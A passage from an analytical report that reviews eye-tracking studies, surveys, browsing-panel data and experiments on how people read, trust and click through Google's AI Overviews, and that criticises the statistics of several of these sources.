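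The study also gives an average scroll depth of 75%, and this can't be right. If the median is 30%, half of the values are 30% or less. The other half can't be more than 100%. The highest possible average is therefore

(30% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 65%

and it would be that high only if everyone in the lower half stopped at exactly 30% and everyone in the upper half reached the very end. Indig explains the gap between the two figures by saying that a few outliers skew the average, but no set of outliers could produce this one.

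Other numbers in the study suggest that the real average was much lower than 75%. Averages by task type run from 34% for discount codes to 54% for practical instructions. PPC Land, which repeats the 75% figure, also gives averages of 54% for phones and 29% for desktop computers. Weighting those by the number of people on each device gives about 44%. The median of 30% is also a little odd, because the description of the method lists only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% as possible values for scroll depth. The coders evidently recorded some values more finely, since the same description mentions an entry of 80.

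Even a correct scroll depth is a poor measure of reading. Goodwin, in *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews*, and Indig both treat the 30% as the share of the text that people read. But someone with a large screen may be able to read most or all of a summary without scrolling, which gives a scroll depth of zero. This could explain why the desktop figure is so much lower than the phone figure. Someone on a phone can also flick to the bottom in a second and score 100%. The 30% from this study and the 67% from the reading-speed calculation measure different things, so both could be accurate for the same person. Goodwin warns that the sample is too small for broad conclusions.

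On phones, 19% of participants clicked something connected with a source inside the summary, such as linked text or a link icon. On desktop computers, people clicked inside the summary 7.4% of the time. PPC Land calls these outbound clicks, but a click on a link icon may only open a list of sources. The phone figure also seems to be a share of people, each of whom should have been shown six summaries. If everyone in the 19% clicked once, the rate per summary would be about 3%, much closer to the roughly 1% that Pew Research Center found in everyday browsing.

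The study is even weaker evidence that summaries reduce clicks. Without a summary, participants went to an outside site in 28% of cases on desktop computers and 38% on phones. But the two tasks without summaries were finding a local tax accountant and finding a phone charger for under $15, and people usually have to visit a site to do either, even when there is a summary. Indig's article also gives the fall in clicks as two thirds on desktop computers and almost half on phones in its opening, but as a half and a third in its conclusion.

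The recordings are more useful for showing where people got their answers, because participants had to announce a final choice. About four times out of five, they chose something other than the AI Overview, such as an ordinary link, a forum, a video or an advertisement, but people aged 25 to 34 on phones chose the summary about half the time. Several tasks involved shopping or money, and Indig notes that his tasks called for more scepticism than many common searches do.

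### People who skip the summary

Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025), in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, interviewed 27 people aged 19 to 80 while they searched on Google, ChatGPT and the voice assistant Alexa. Everyone looked up whether the herb St John's wort works against depression, and then a question of their own. The participants were cautious about AI Overviews and frequently skipped them for the ordinary results. Many of them liked ChatGPT for its speed and clarity, including some who doubted its accuracy, so they weren't avoiding AI in general.

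This is hard to reconcile with the 27 seconds that people in Melbourne spent on the average summary, but several differences between the studies could explain it. Wardle and colleagues interviewed people in the summer and autumn of 2024, just after AI Overviews had launched. They had planned to ask about the older answer boxes and hadn't known that AI Overviews were coming. Their topic was mostly health, which Allawati and colleagues left out, and people may be warier of a summary when a mistake could harm them. The interviewers also asked participants whether they trusted what they saw and why, which encourages caution.

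Interviews and eye-tracking studies may differ in what counts as skipping a summary. If a person looks at a summary for five seconds, decides against it and scrolls on, an interviewer would reasonably say the person skipped it, but an eye tracker would record about 20 fixations on it.

Indig and van Buskirk found that people scrolled further on health questions (52% on average) than on searches for discount codes (34%). They interpret this as scepticism, with people reading more closely when they have more to lose. They also found that people who scrolled further trusted the summary more (a correlation of 0.38). This could mean that reading further increased their trust, or that people who already trusted the summary were more willing to keep reading.

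### Set tasks and being watched

People in these studies probably read more than they do in everyday searches. In trial runs, Allawati and colleagues noticed that people took longer over the tasks when a researcher stayed in the room, so they decided to leave participants alone. The participants still knew that a machine was recording their eyes. Indig and van Buskirk estimate that talking aloud may have added 5 to 10 seconds to the time people spent on a part of the page. Their average for AI Overviews was 31 seconds, so without the talking it might have been between 21 and 26.

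Set tasks also give people a reason to keep going until they have an answer. Wu and colleagues asked people to write down the answer to each question, and nearly everyone who saw only links opened at least one. Outside a laboratory, people often give up, get distracted or decide that the question wasn't important. The researchers in Melbourne also gave people ten questions in a row, each with a summary, although many everyday searches aren't questions and most don't produce a summary.

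An invented task may reduce reading in one respect, because people care less about it. Wardle and colleagues got some of their most passionate responses when participants searched for something that affected their own lives. Moran, Rosala and Brown (2025), of the usability consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, asked participants to bring their own research tasks. They found that old search habits persisted and that many people still went to Google by default. However, people expect to read when they do research tasks.

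Participants in Melbourne had more reason to look carefully at the results than people do in most everyday searches. They received a gift voucher for their time and had to rate how relevant and how difficult the results were after every task. People searching at home don't have to rate anything, and some participants in Agarwal and Sen's experiment didn't even notice that their summaries had disappeared.

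## What people say they see, click and trust

Surveys cover far more people than eye-tracking studies, and cover everyday searches instead of set tasks. In the large surveys of 2025 and 2026, 54% to 65% of people said they see AI answers in search results, depending on the question. About half of those who had seen them said they had some trust in them. A third said they regularly click through to the sources, which is hard to reconcile with recorded browsing.

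### How many people say they see summaries

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, runs the main international survey. For its *Generative AI and news report 2025*, the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Overall, 54% said they had seen an AI-generated answer to one of their searches in the last week, and 19% didn't know. Only 34% had used a standalone AI system such as ChatGPT that week, which means many people who saw AI answers in search weren't using a standalone system.

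YouGov filled quotas for age, gender, region and political leaning instead of choosing people at random, so the survey has no conventional margin of error. The Reuters Institute generally ignores differences of two percentage points or less. It also warns that people who join online panels tend to be better educated and more politically active than average.

In Argentina, 70% of respondents said they had seen an AI answer, compared with 64% in the UK, 61% in the US and 29% in France. The French figure is surprisingly high because, as far as the Reuters Institute knew, Google had not yet introduced AI Overviews there. Some French respondents may have used another search engine that gave AI answers, or counted a question they put to a chatbot. Others may have mistaken an ordinary answer box for AI. If so, people in other countries presumably make the same mistake, and some of their reported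 sightings are probably wrong too.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway to its survey. YouGov questioned 18,921 people between 14 August and 28 September 2026, and 57% said they had come across AI in a search engine in the last week, according to *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), an article on the Portuguese news site ECO. This is weak evidence of a rise from 54%, because three of the countries were new and the 57% appears to come from a broader question about AI in everyday services, including phones and social media.

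Pew Research Center's surveys are better for estimating shares of the US population because Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses. In August 2025, it surveyed 5,153 adults for *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. In that survey, 65% said they come across summaries at least sometimes, including 45% who do so often or extremely often. Another 17% said rarely or never, and 13% weren't sure.

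In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults whether they "ever read" AI summaries at the top of search results. In *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 60% said yes, 30% said no and 10% were not sure, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. The word "ever" sets a low bar, since someone who read one summary last year would answer yes along with someone who reads every one.

| Survey | When | People | What they reported | Share |
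| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters Institute | June to July 2025 | About 12,000 in six countries | Saw an AI answer to a search in the last week | 54% |
| Pew Research Center | August 2025 | 5,153 US adults | Come across AI summaries at least sometimes | 65% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Ever read AI summaries | 60% |
| Reuters Institute | August to September 2026 | 18,921 in nine countries | Came across AI in a search engine in the last week | 57% |

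Younger adults are much more likely than older ones to say they see and read AI summaries. In Pew's 2025 survey, 62% of adults under 30 said they see summaries at least often, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. The gap in reading was somewhat smaller. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* reports that 72% of the youngest group say they read them, compared with 68% of people aged 30 to 49, 59% of those aged 50 to 64 and 38% of the oldest group. Older people may search less, type fewer questions or be less sure what they are looking at, since 14% of the oldest group answered "not sure", twice the share among the youngest.

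College graduates are also more likely than other adults to see summaries at least often (57% against 38%). Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 63% of men and 57% of women read summaries, a small difference.

Browsing records offer a partial check on these answers. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 61% of American respondents said they had seen a summary in the last week. But only 58% of the people in Pew Research Center's browsing panel got one in all of March 2025, so the share who got one in any single week of that month can't have been higher.

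Some of those people may have misremembered, but the two figures are a few months apart, and Google was showing more summaries over time. The panel's records also leave out other search engines and any device that Pew wasn't tracking. Researchers would have to question people whose searches they had also recorded to find out how accurate the survey answers are.

### Trust and usefulness

Half of the people who had seen an AI answer told the Reuters Institute that they trust such answers, and 53% of those who had seen summaries told Pew that they have at least some trust in them. The surveys differ more on distrust. In the Reuters Institute's survey, between a quarter and a third said they neither trusted nor distrusted the answers, so at most about 25% expressed distrust. In Pew's survey, 46% had little or no trust, probably because people with no strong view had to pick a side.

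Only 6% of the people in Pew's survey who had seen summaries trusted them a lot. 20% found them extremely or very useful, 52% somewhat useful, and 28% not too useful or not useful at all. A quarter of adults under 30 rated them extremely or very useful, compared with 12% of those 65 and over. Trust was higher among people with high incomes (63%) than among those with low incomes (50%), but Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers. Across the Reuters Institute's six countries, trust was lowest in the UK and highest in Japan, though the differences were fairly small.

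When the Reuters Institute asked people to explain their answers, those who trusted the summaries mostly mentioned speed and convenience. Many also thought that AI knows more because it draws on so much material. One person wrote that the answer is "usually close to what I'm looking for". Many people said that for health and politics they treat the AI answer as a first pass and check it elsewhere. A single question about trust can't capture these differences, since the same person could trust a summary about how to freeze rice and distrust one about a medicine.

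### Why people report more clicking than the records contain

Among people who had seen an AI answer in the last week, 33% told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through to the answer's sources. Another 37% said they sometimes do, and 28% said they rarely or never do. Nearly 40% of people aged 18 to 24 said always or often, compared with 28% of those aged 55 and over.

Pew's browsing panel clicked a link inside the summary on just 1% of visits to pages that had one, as Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* notes. The Reuters Institute calls its own results "broadly in line" with web-tracking data. That is true only in the loose sense that most people don't click regularly. Suppose that people who said "always" or "often" really clicked on one summary in four, and that nobody else ever clicked. The overall rate would still be

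33% × 25% ≈ 8%

or about eight times what Pew recorded.

Some of this gap could arise even if everyone answered accurately, because a survey counts people and a browsing log counts visits. If one person gets two summaries in a month and clicks a source in both, while another gets 98 and never clicks, half of these people always click, but only 2% of visits include a click. Some respondents may also have been thinking of any link on the results page, including the ordinary ones below the summary.

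A percentage can change even more depending on who is counted. In the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, 4% of all respondents in 27 markets always or often click from chatbots to the original sources, according to The Decoder. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, gives 42% from the same report, but as a share of chatbot users. Since about 10% of people get news from chatbots each week, 42% of that group is about 4% of everyone. The Decoder reports that 19% of all respondents click through from search engines. As a share of all respondents, the 33% for AI answers would be about 18% (54% × 33%).

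Faulty memory probably inflates reported clicking as well. Someone may remember opening a source to check the dose of a medicine and forget the 30 searches where they read a line and left. People may also claim to do what they think a careful reader should do. The Reuters Institute lists both faulty recall and the wish to make a good impression as possible sources of error in its survey.

Among people who distrust AI answers, 20% said they always or often click, compared with 46% of those who trust the answers. This suggests that people don't click mostly to check doubtful answers. The Reuters Institute suggests that people click to learn more, or that they come to trust the answers because the sources match. Some people may also give positive replies to the questions about both trust and clicking simply because they like the feature.

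Morning Consult, a polling company, asked 2,208 US adults in May 2025 what they typically do when they search. 10% said they refer only to the AI summary, 18% said they usually refer to it but sometimes scroll further down, and 31% said they use the summary and the standard results equally often. These are descriptions of habits, so they have the same weaknesses as the answers about clicking. They also concern scrolling, and a person can scroll through a page of links without opening any.

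A different error arises when people don't realise that a summary was written by AI and answer that they haven't seen one. The Reuters Institute then leaves them out of its results on clicking. Those who remain have probably paid more attention to summaries than most, which would raise the reported click rate. Many people don't seem to connect AI with search. In Pew's 2026 survey, 29% named chatbots as the first type of AI that came to mind, and 3% named search engines. Verasight, another polling company, tried to help people recognise summaries by mentioning the label "AI Overview" in its question and saying where on the page the summary appears.

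### An experiment that gave people a summary to read

Researchers can test recognition directly if they control what is on the page. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this kind, run in April 2025 with 2,004 US adults from Prolific. The researchers (a different team from the Xu and colleagues who audited trending queries) mainly tested whether a summary changes people's opinions, but they also asked participants whether they had noticed it.

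Each participant saw an imitation results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. It listed 12 invented results in random order, with four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the summaries from the same results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms, so they added no new information.

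Afterwards, people rated the product or practice on a six-point scale from bad to good, and on similar scales from harmful to beneficial and foolish to wise. They also said how likely they were to consume it and whether they supported restrictions. The average attitude score was 3.43 without a summary, 3.81 with a summary of benefits and 3.05 with a summary of harms. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Positive numbers mean a shift in favour of the product.

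| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to consume | 0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Views on restrictions | 0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

These effects are small by the usual conventions. Xu, Dash and colleagues tested the two kinds of summary together and concluded that summaries changed all three outcomes. On its own, a summary of benefits clearly changed only attitudes. But the difference in strength between the two kinds wasn't statistically significant for any outcome, so it could be chance. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top had a smaller effect on attitudes and no clear effect on the other two outcomes.

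Summaries of benefits influenced people more when they knew little about the subject or trusted AI in general. But people rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so the page could have affected those ratings.

### Whether people in the experiment read the summary

Xu, Dash and colleagues asked people whether they had read the summary, but did not track their eyes or test what they remembered. Of the 1,608 people who got a summary, 1,214 (76%) said they had noticed and read it. The share was 78% when the summary was at the top and 73% when it was in the middle.

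About 20% of participants were wrong about whether their page had included an AI summary, although they answered within minutes of seeing it. Some missed a summary, and others reported one that wasn't there. The label was in small type, and one participant wrote to the researchers afterwards to say they had answered "no" by mistake. People who failed to recognise the summary averaged 91 seconds on the page, compared with 101 seconds for those who recognised it. Answers about the past week are therefore likely to contain at least as many errors.

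The study's participants spent an average of 86.4 seconds on the page without a summary and about 99 seconds, averaged over the four other groups, on pages with one. The researchers also report that reading times did not differ significantly between the groups, and they infer that people paid similar attention with and without a summary. But their test compared all five groups at once, which makes a difference between one group and the rest harder to detect. Comparing just the people who got a summary with those who didn't, using the published figures, gives a difference of 12.5 seconds with a standard error of about 4.7. That difference is unlikely to be chance, although reading times are skewed and nobody planned this comparison in advance.

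At 238 words per minute, a person can read about half of a 100-word summary in 12.5 seconds. People may have read more of the summary and spent less time on the other results.

### From an assigned summary to ordinary searching

These effects would be smaller in everyday searching, because many searches produce no summary and people don't read every summary they get. For searches on a given subject, a rough estimate is

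average shift = shift among readers × share of searches with a summary × share of those summaries that people read

In the experiment, the average shift in attitude was about 0.39 points on the six-point scale, and that average includes people who said they hadn't read the summary. If the summary had no effect on them, the shift among readers was

0.39 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.51 points

In Pew's data from spring 2025, about 60% of searches that began with a question word produced a summary. If people read half of those summaries, which is a guess, the average shift would be

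0.51 × 60% × 50% ≈ 0.15 points

or about two fifths of the effect in the experiment. Pew's finding that 60% of Americans ever read summaries can't replace the guess, because it is a share of people, not of summaries.

The effect on the whole population would be smaller still, since most people don't look up raw milk in a given month. The experiment also used deliberately one-sided summaries, and a real AI Overview that covered both benefits and harms might not move opinion. People answered the questions straight after seeing the page, so nobody knows how long the shift lasted.

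The effect could be larger in real searches, because people often know little about the subjects they search for and may see similar summaries repeatedly. But real searchers can open the links, which the participants couldn't. Xu, Dash and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and also that people's existing views affect what they type. Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which also asked people how satisfied they were, needs less adjustment because its participants made their own searches and Google decided which ones got a summary.

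## What browsing panels show people do next

A browsing panel records what people did after a search, so its results don't depend on memory. In March 2025, members of Pew's panel clicked an ordinary result on 8% of their visits to results pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to those without one. But the searches that get summaries differ from the rest, and people may click less after them even without a summary. Estimates from commercial panels of the US zero-click rate, the share of searches that end without a click, range from 22% to 68%, largely because the panels count different things and some leave out phones.

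### How Pew sorted the next page visited

For *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Pew Research Center started with 1,254 people who had answered one of its surveys in November 2023. They belonged to a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits from randomly chosen home addresses, and they had installed a tracking app on at least one phone, tablet or computer. By March 2025, 1,102 were still in the panel. Of these, 992 agreed to share their browsing records, and 900 were active that month.

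The records included each page's address and the time and length of each visit. Pew excluded visits of zero seconds and merged repeat visits to the same page within a second. Google results pages accounted for 91,121 of the remaining 2,457,176 visits, or about 4%.

These records showed which pages people visited but not what they clicked, so Chapekis and colleagues inferred the clicks by comparing the next address in a person's log with the links on the results page. They sorted what people did next into five actions. The table combines two of these, searching again and leaving for another site, into one row. The figures in that row are what remains after subtracting the other rows, and they are consistent with the "around two-thirds" that Pew Research Center gives.

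| Next action | How the researchers recognised it | With a summary | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked a source in the summary | The next page matched one of the first three cited sources | 1% | – |
| Clicked a search result | The next page matched a link on the first page of results | 8% | 15% |
| Searched Google again, or left for another site | The next page was a different Google results page, or matched none of the links | about 65% | about 69% |
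| Ended the session | The person left the browser for at least five seconds | 26% | 16% |

Counting both kinds of click, people opened a link on about 9% of visits to pages with a summary, a rate 40% lower than on pages without one. Lost clicks account for only six points of the ten-point difference in ended sessions. The other four points come from fewer people searching again or going elsewhere. Perhaps summaries save some people a second search.

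### Errors in the sorting

The researchers repeated March's searches in April, so they probably put some visits in the wrong group. The repeats took place on 10 and 11 April according to the conference paper, and between 7 and 17 April according to the July report, so a search from 1 March was at least five weeks old when it was repeated.

If such errors had nothing to do with clicking, they would make the gap look too small. Suppose a fifth of the visits that Pew counted as having a summary didn't have one, and 5% of the other visits did. If *a* is the true click rate with a summary and *b* the true rate without, then

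8% = 0.8*a* + 0.2*b*

15% = 0.05*a* + 0.95*b*

which gives about 6% for *a* and 15.5% for *b*. The errors may not have been random, though. Google was adding summaries quickly that spring. Semrush (2025), a company that sells search-marketing tools, found them for 6.5% of its tracked keywords in January and nearly 25% in July. If Google added them mostly to searches that few people clicked on anyway, Pew's errors would have widened the gap instead.

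The 1% figure for clicks on cited sources is also uncertain. Pew collected at most three sources per summary, although 88% of summaries cited three or more, so it missed clicks on a fourth or fifth source. The sources it collected may also differ from the ones a panelist saw, because they change from one search to the next. But when a page appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted any click on it as a click in the summary, which pushes the 1% up. Even if Pew missed half the clicks on sources, the true rate would only be about 2%.

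The researchers classify each results page only by what the person does next. If someone reads a summary, rewords the query and then opens a result, they record another search for the first page and a click for the second. On a phone, a link to YouTube or Reddit may open in that site's app, which may look like the end of the session.

Pew also didn't separate out pages with featured snippets, as Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* points out. Estimates of the share of results pages with a featured snippet range from 11% to 80%, so it's hard to correct for them.

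### Google's reply

Google objected to the study as soon as it came out, telling Search Engine Roundtable that the methodology was flawed and the queries were unrepresentative. It added that it sends billions of clicks to websites every day and had "not observed significant drops in aggregate web traffic".

Google didn't say how the queries were unusual, although it has the data to show this. Pew's panel is less open to this criticism than most, because Ipsos chose home addresses at random to recruit it. But its click data come from only the 647 panelists who searched Google. People who let a company track their browsing may also search differently from people who refuse, and a list of web addresses may miss searches in Google's phone app.

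Other critics made weaker arguments about sample size. Duane Forrester, who used to work on Microsoft's Bing, complains in Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged* that Pew looked at about 66,000 queries out of almost 500 billion a month. That fraction hardly matters, because a sample's accuracy depends on how many people are in it and how the researchers chose them, which is why a poll of 2,000 people can describe a country. The article also cites Pew's margins of error, such as 13.7 percentage points for adults under 30, but those apply to shares of people within one age group, while the comparison of 8% with 15% uses visits from the whole panel.

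Google's claim about total traffic doesn't contradict Pew's result. Suppose summaries caused the whole difference and appeared on 18% of visits. Clicks per visit would then average

0.18 × 9% + 0.82 × 15% ≈ 13.9%

instead of 15%, a fall of about 7%. Google could still send out as many clicks as before if people searched about 8% more.

Two weeks later, Reid wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that total organic clicks had been "relatively stable year-over-year", and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning those after which the user doesn't quickly go back. She gave no figures, as Search Engine Roundtable complained. AI Overviews had also launched in the US a year earlier, so her baseline already included summaries. Reid accepted part of the publishers' argument. She wrote that people who ask when the next full moon is may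 be satisfied with the answer and not click further, and that some sites had lost traffic while others gained it.

Aaron Smith of Pew defended the study to the BBC, saying its findings were broadly consistent with those of web analytics firms, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because many of those firms also compare searches that got a summary with different searches that didn't.

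### How a gap can appear when summaries have no effect

Imagine 1,000 searches, of which 700 are informational and 300 are navigational. People click a result after 40% of the informational searches and 80% of the navigational ones, whether or not there is a summary. Google puts a summary on 53% of the informational searches and 15% of the navigational ones, the rates Agarwal and Sen found.

| | Informational searches | Navigational searches | All searches | All clicks | Click rate |
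| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a summary | 371 | 45 | 416 | 184 | 44% |
| Without a summary | 329 | 255 | 584 | 336 | 57% |

In this example, the click rate is 13 percentage points lower for searches with a summary than for those without one, even though the summaries prevented no clicks. The gap arises because people click less after informational searches, which make up 89% of the searches with a summary and 56% of those without one.

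The click rates are invented, but the pattern behind them is real. In *What 13 Billion Google Searches Reveal About Zero-Click Behavior*, Dombrowski (2026) analysed records from Datos, a company that tracks the browsing of millions of people. She found that people who searched for a site by name, such as YouTube or Gmail, almost always clicked, while searches for live sports scores were the most likely to end without a click. Google seldom summarises sport, so those searches lower the click rate of results pages without a summary and shrink the gap between them and pages with one. The mix of queries can therefore bias a raw comparison in either direction.

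### The regression

Chapekis and colleagues tried to deal with this by fitting a mixed-effects logistic regression to all 91,121 visits. A logistic regression predicts the odds of an event, which are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance of a click means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. "Mixed-effects" means the model also includes each panelist's own tendency to click, so it can allow for the possibility that people who rarely click make more of the searches that get summaries.

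The fitted model for clicking a result is

ln(odds) = −2.721 − 0.681*A* − 0.152*Q* + 0.037*N* − 0.0095*L* + 0.123*AQ* + 0.124*AN* + 0.0194*AL* + *u*

where *A* is 1 if the page had an AI Overview, *Q* is 1 if the query began with a question word, *N* is 1 if it contained both a noun and a verb, *L* is its length in words, and *u* is the panelist's personal tendency.

When *Q*, *N* and *L* are all zero, an AI Overview changes the log-odds of a click by −0.681. This multiplies the odds by e^(−0.681) ≈ 0.51, making them about half what they are without one. No real query has zero words, but the multiplier for a one-word query is nearly the same (0.52).

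The three products with *A*, called interaction terms, let the association depend on the query. All three are positive, so the association is weaker for longer queries, questions and queries with a noun and a verb. Take the two-word query "garden furniture" and the ten-word question "why does bread dough stop rising in a cold kitchen". For the question, the change in the log-odds is

−0.681 + 0.123 + 0.124 + 10 × 0.0194 ≈ −0.240

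and e^(−0.240) ≈ 0.79, so its odds of a click are 21% lower with an AI Overview.

| | "garden furniture" | The question about dough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds with an AI Overview, relative to without | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Chance of a click without an AI Overview | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| Chance of a click with one | 3.3% | 4.0% |

These chances are for a panelist whose *u* is zero. They are lower than Pew's 8% and 15% because a minority of people click far more than the rest and raise the average. The standard deviation of *u* is 1.614, so someone one standard deviation above zero has five times the odds of clicking, which is a bigger difference than the one between searches with and without a summary. That person's chance of a click after searching for "garden furniture" is about 24% without an AI Overview and 15% with one.

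Some of the terms are too uncertain to rely on. The length interaction is significant at the 1% level, but the interaction with nouns and verbs is significant only at the 10% level, and the interaction with question words isn't significant even at that level. If those last two were actually zero, the ratio for the dough question would be about 0.61 instead of 0.79, although refitting the model without them would also change the other numbers a little. The separate effect of having a noun and a verb (0.037) isn't significant either.

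A second model predicts whether people end the session. For the reference query, the odds of ending it are about 61% higher with an AI Overview. For the dough question, they are about 30% higher, mostly because people who ask questions end their sessions more often even without a summary.

The adjustment accounts for a query's wording but not its purpose. "Facebook" and "photosynthesis" are both single words with no verb, so the model treats them as the same kind of query, although one is a request for a site and the other is probably a request for an explanation. If all 1,000 searches in the invented example had similar wording and came from similar people, this kind of regression would give a coefficient of about −0.53 for summaries even if they had no effect. Differences in purpose could therefore contribute a lot to the real coefficient. Chapekis and colleagues say that their data can't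 support causal claims, which need an experiment like Agarwal and Sen's.

### Zero-click rates from commercial panels

Commercial panels are far larger than Pew's, but their zero-click rates depend heavily on what the company counts. Datos and SparkToro, a company that sells audience research, publish a quarterly report on desktop searches. In March 2026, 22.4% of US searches ended without a click, according to PPC Land, and in another 15% to 16% the user reworded the query and searched again. A further 14.8% led to another Google property, such as YouTube or Maps, as EMARKETER's *Google is keeping more search traffic in its own ecosystem* reports. So the same month's data can give three zero-click rates:

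- 22%, counting only searches with no further action on the page
- about 38%, if searching again also counts as zero-click
- about 53%, if a visit to another Google property counts as well

Anicca's *The State of Search in 2025* uses the widest definition and reports a rate of 56% for the last quarter of 2025. On the narrowest definition, the rate was 24.5% in December 2025.

SparkToro's *In 2026, Less than One Third of Google Searches* (2026) reports the highest recent share of zero-click searches, 68.01% for January to April 2026. The data come from a panel run by Similarweb, which sells web-traffic data, and unlike the quarterly reports they include phones. Searching again counts as zero-click, but visiting another Google property counts as a click. Search Engine Roundtable reports that about two thirds of the remaining 32% went to the open web. It also reports 276 clicks to the open web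 per 1,000 searches. That is more than two thirds of the 320 searches that led to a click, presumably because some led to several.

| Source | Period and devices | What counts as zero-click | US rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPC Land, from Datos | March 2026, desktop | No click and no further search | 22.4% |
| Anicca, from Datos | October to December 2025, desktop | No visit to a site outside Google | 56% |
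| Dombrowski, from Datos | October 2024 to December 2025, 94.5% desktop | A session with no click recorded | 49% |
| SparkToro, from Similarweb | January to April 2026, browsers on phones and desktop | No click, or another search | 68% |

Phones account for much of the difference between the panels. Dombrowski found a US zero-click rate of 66% on phones, 17 points higher than on desktop. SparkToro assumed that two thirds of searches are on phones, so its overall rate mostly reflects phone searches. It also treated a phone session as over after ten seconds of inactivity. The median summary in Pew's data had 67 words, which takes about 17 seconds to read at 238 words per minute. If reading without touching the screen counts as inactivity, a search would be recorded as zero-click even if the person tapped a link after finishing the summary. SparkToro also left out Google's phone app, where it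 suspects the zero-click rate is even higher. Among five other countries in the same panel, SparkToro found the highest rate in the UK and the lowest in Germany.

SparkToro puts the US zero-click rate for 2024 at 60.45% and says the rise since then is "almost certainly" due to AI Overviews. But the 2024 figure came from Datos and the 2026 figure from Similarweb, so part of the rise may reflect the change of panel. The 2024 numbers are also inconsistent. SparkToro says the share of searches with at least one click fell by 9.51 points, or 22.9%, which implies that it was 41.5% in 2024. That share and the zero-click rate should total 100%, but they add up to 102%.

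Within the Datos panel, the trend is less steady. Dombrowski reports that the worldwide zero-click rate rose only 2.6 points over 15 months, and says that the data can't separate AI Overviews from Google's other answer features. Her figures are also inconsistent, since the overall rate of 46.96% is higher than the 45.6% she gives for the highest month. The narrow US rate fell in early 2026. The share of US searches that led to an organic click then fell from 44.9% in March to 40% in June, according to Datos' *State of Search Q2 2026*.

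People's reasons for searching changed too. Informational searches rose from about 60% to 65% of US Google searches between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while navigational searches fell from 22.9% to 16.4%, according to Search Engine Journal. At the click rates in the invented example, moving six searches in every hundred from navigational to informational would lower the overall click rate by 2.4 points, even if no page changed.

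Most of these companies have something to sell to websites that are losing clicks. SparkToro's article recommends the company's research tool and announces a book by the article's author, *Zero Click Marketing*. Semrush owns Datos and sells software for tracking AI Overviews. Dombrowski wrote for iPullRank, a search-marketing agency. These interests give them a reason to lead with a dramatic figure, though that doesn't make their records wrong.

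Pew's click rates are likely to be too low, both for pages with an AI summary and for pages without one. Datos recorded organic clicks after roughly 45% of US desktop searches, three times Pew's 15% for pages without a summary. The year and the devices differ, but Pew's method must explain some of the gap. Pew counted a click on a link that had dropped off the page by April as leaving for another site, and probably did the same with clicks on advertisements. Its comparison between the two kinds of page is accurate only if it missed the same proportion of clicks on each.

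Two companies compared searches with and without summaries and got opposite results. Similarweb found a median zero-click rate of about 60% without an AI Overview and 80% with one. Like Pew's raw figures, this comparison doesn't account for differences between the searches that get summaries and those that don't. Similarweb also counts opening a business's profile on the results page as zero-click. Semrush avoided the problem of comparing different searches by following keywords that had no AI Overview in May 2025 but had one in October. Their zero-click rate fell slightly, from 33.75% to 31.53%.

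Semrush takes this as a sign that the searches were already unlikely to lead to a click. But anything else that changed between May and October could also have moved the rate. Semrush based its conclusion only on the before-and-after figures, whereas a difference-in-differences comparison would subtract the change among keywords that never gained a summary. The keywords may also have been unusual. Navigational searches grew from under 1% of the keywords with AI Overviews in January to 10% in October, and someone looking for a particular site will usually click through to it even with a summary above the link.

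## What happened when summaries were removed at random

To avoid comparing different searches, Agarwal and Sen picked people at random and hid their summaries. When Google produced a summary, people who could see it made about 40% fewer clicks to outside sites than people whose browsers hid it. The two groups rated Google Search equally highly afterwards.

### The extension and the three groups

Agarwal and Sen's extension for desktop Chrome records people's searches, clicks and scrolling, and can also change a results page as it loads. For two weeks in January and February 2026, each participant was in one of three groups:

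- The control group (396 people) used Google as usual.
- The hidden-summary group (374 people) used Google without AI Overviews. The extension removed each summary and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- The AI Mode group (295 people) got AI Mode instead of the ordinary results page whenever they searched.

People were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should have differed only by chance. Agarwal and Sen found no significant differences between them in age, sex, race, attitudes to AI or earlier browsing. Slow pages wouldn't have alerted people to the experiment, since PPC Land reports that pages took 2.02 seconds to load in the hidden-summary group and 1.97 seconds in the control group.

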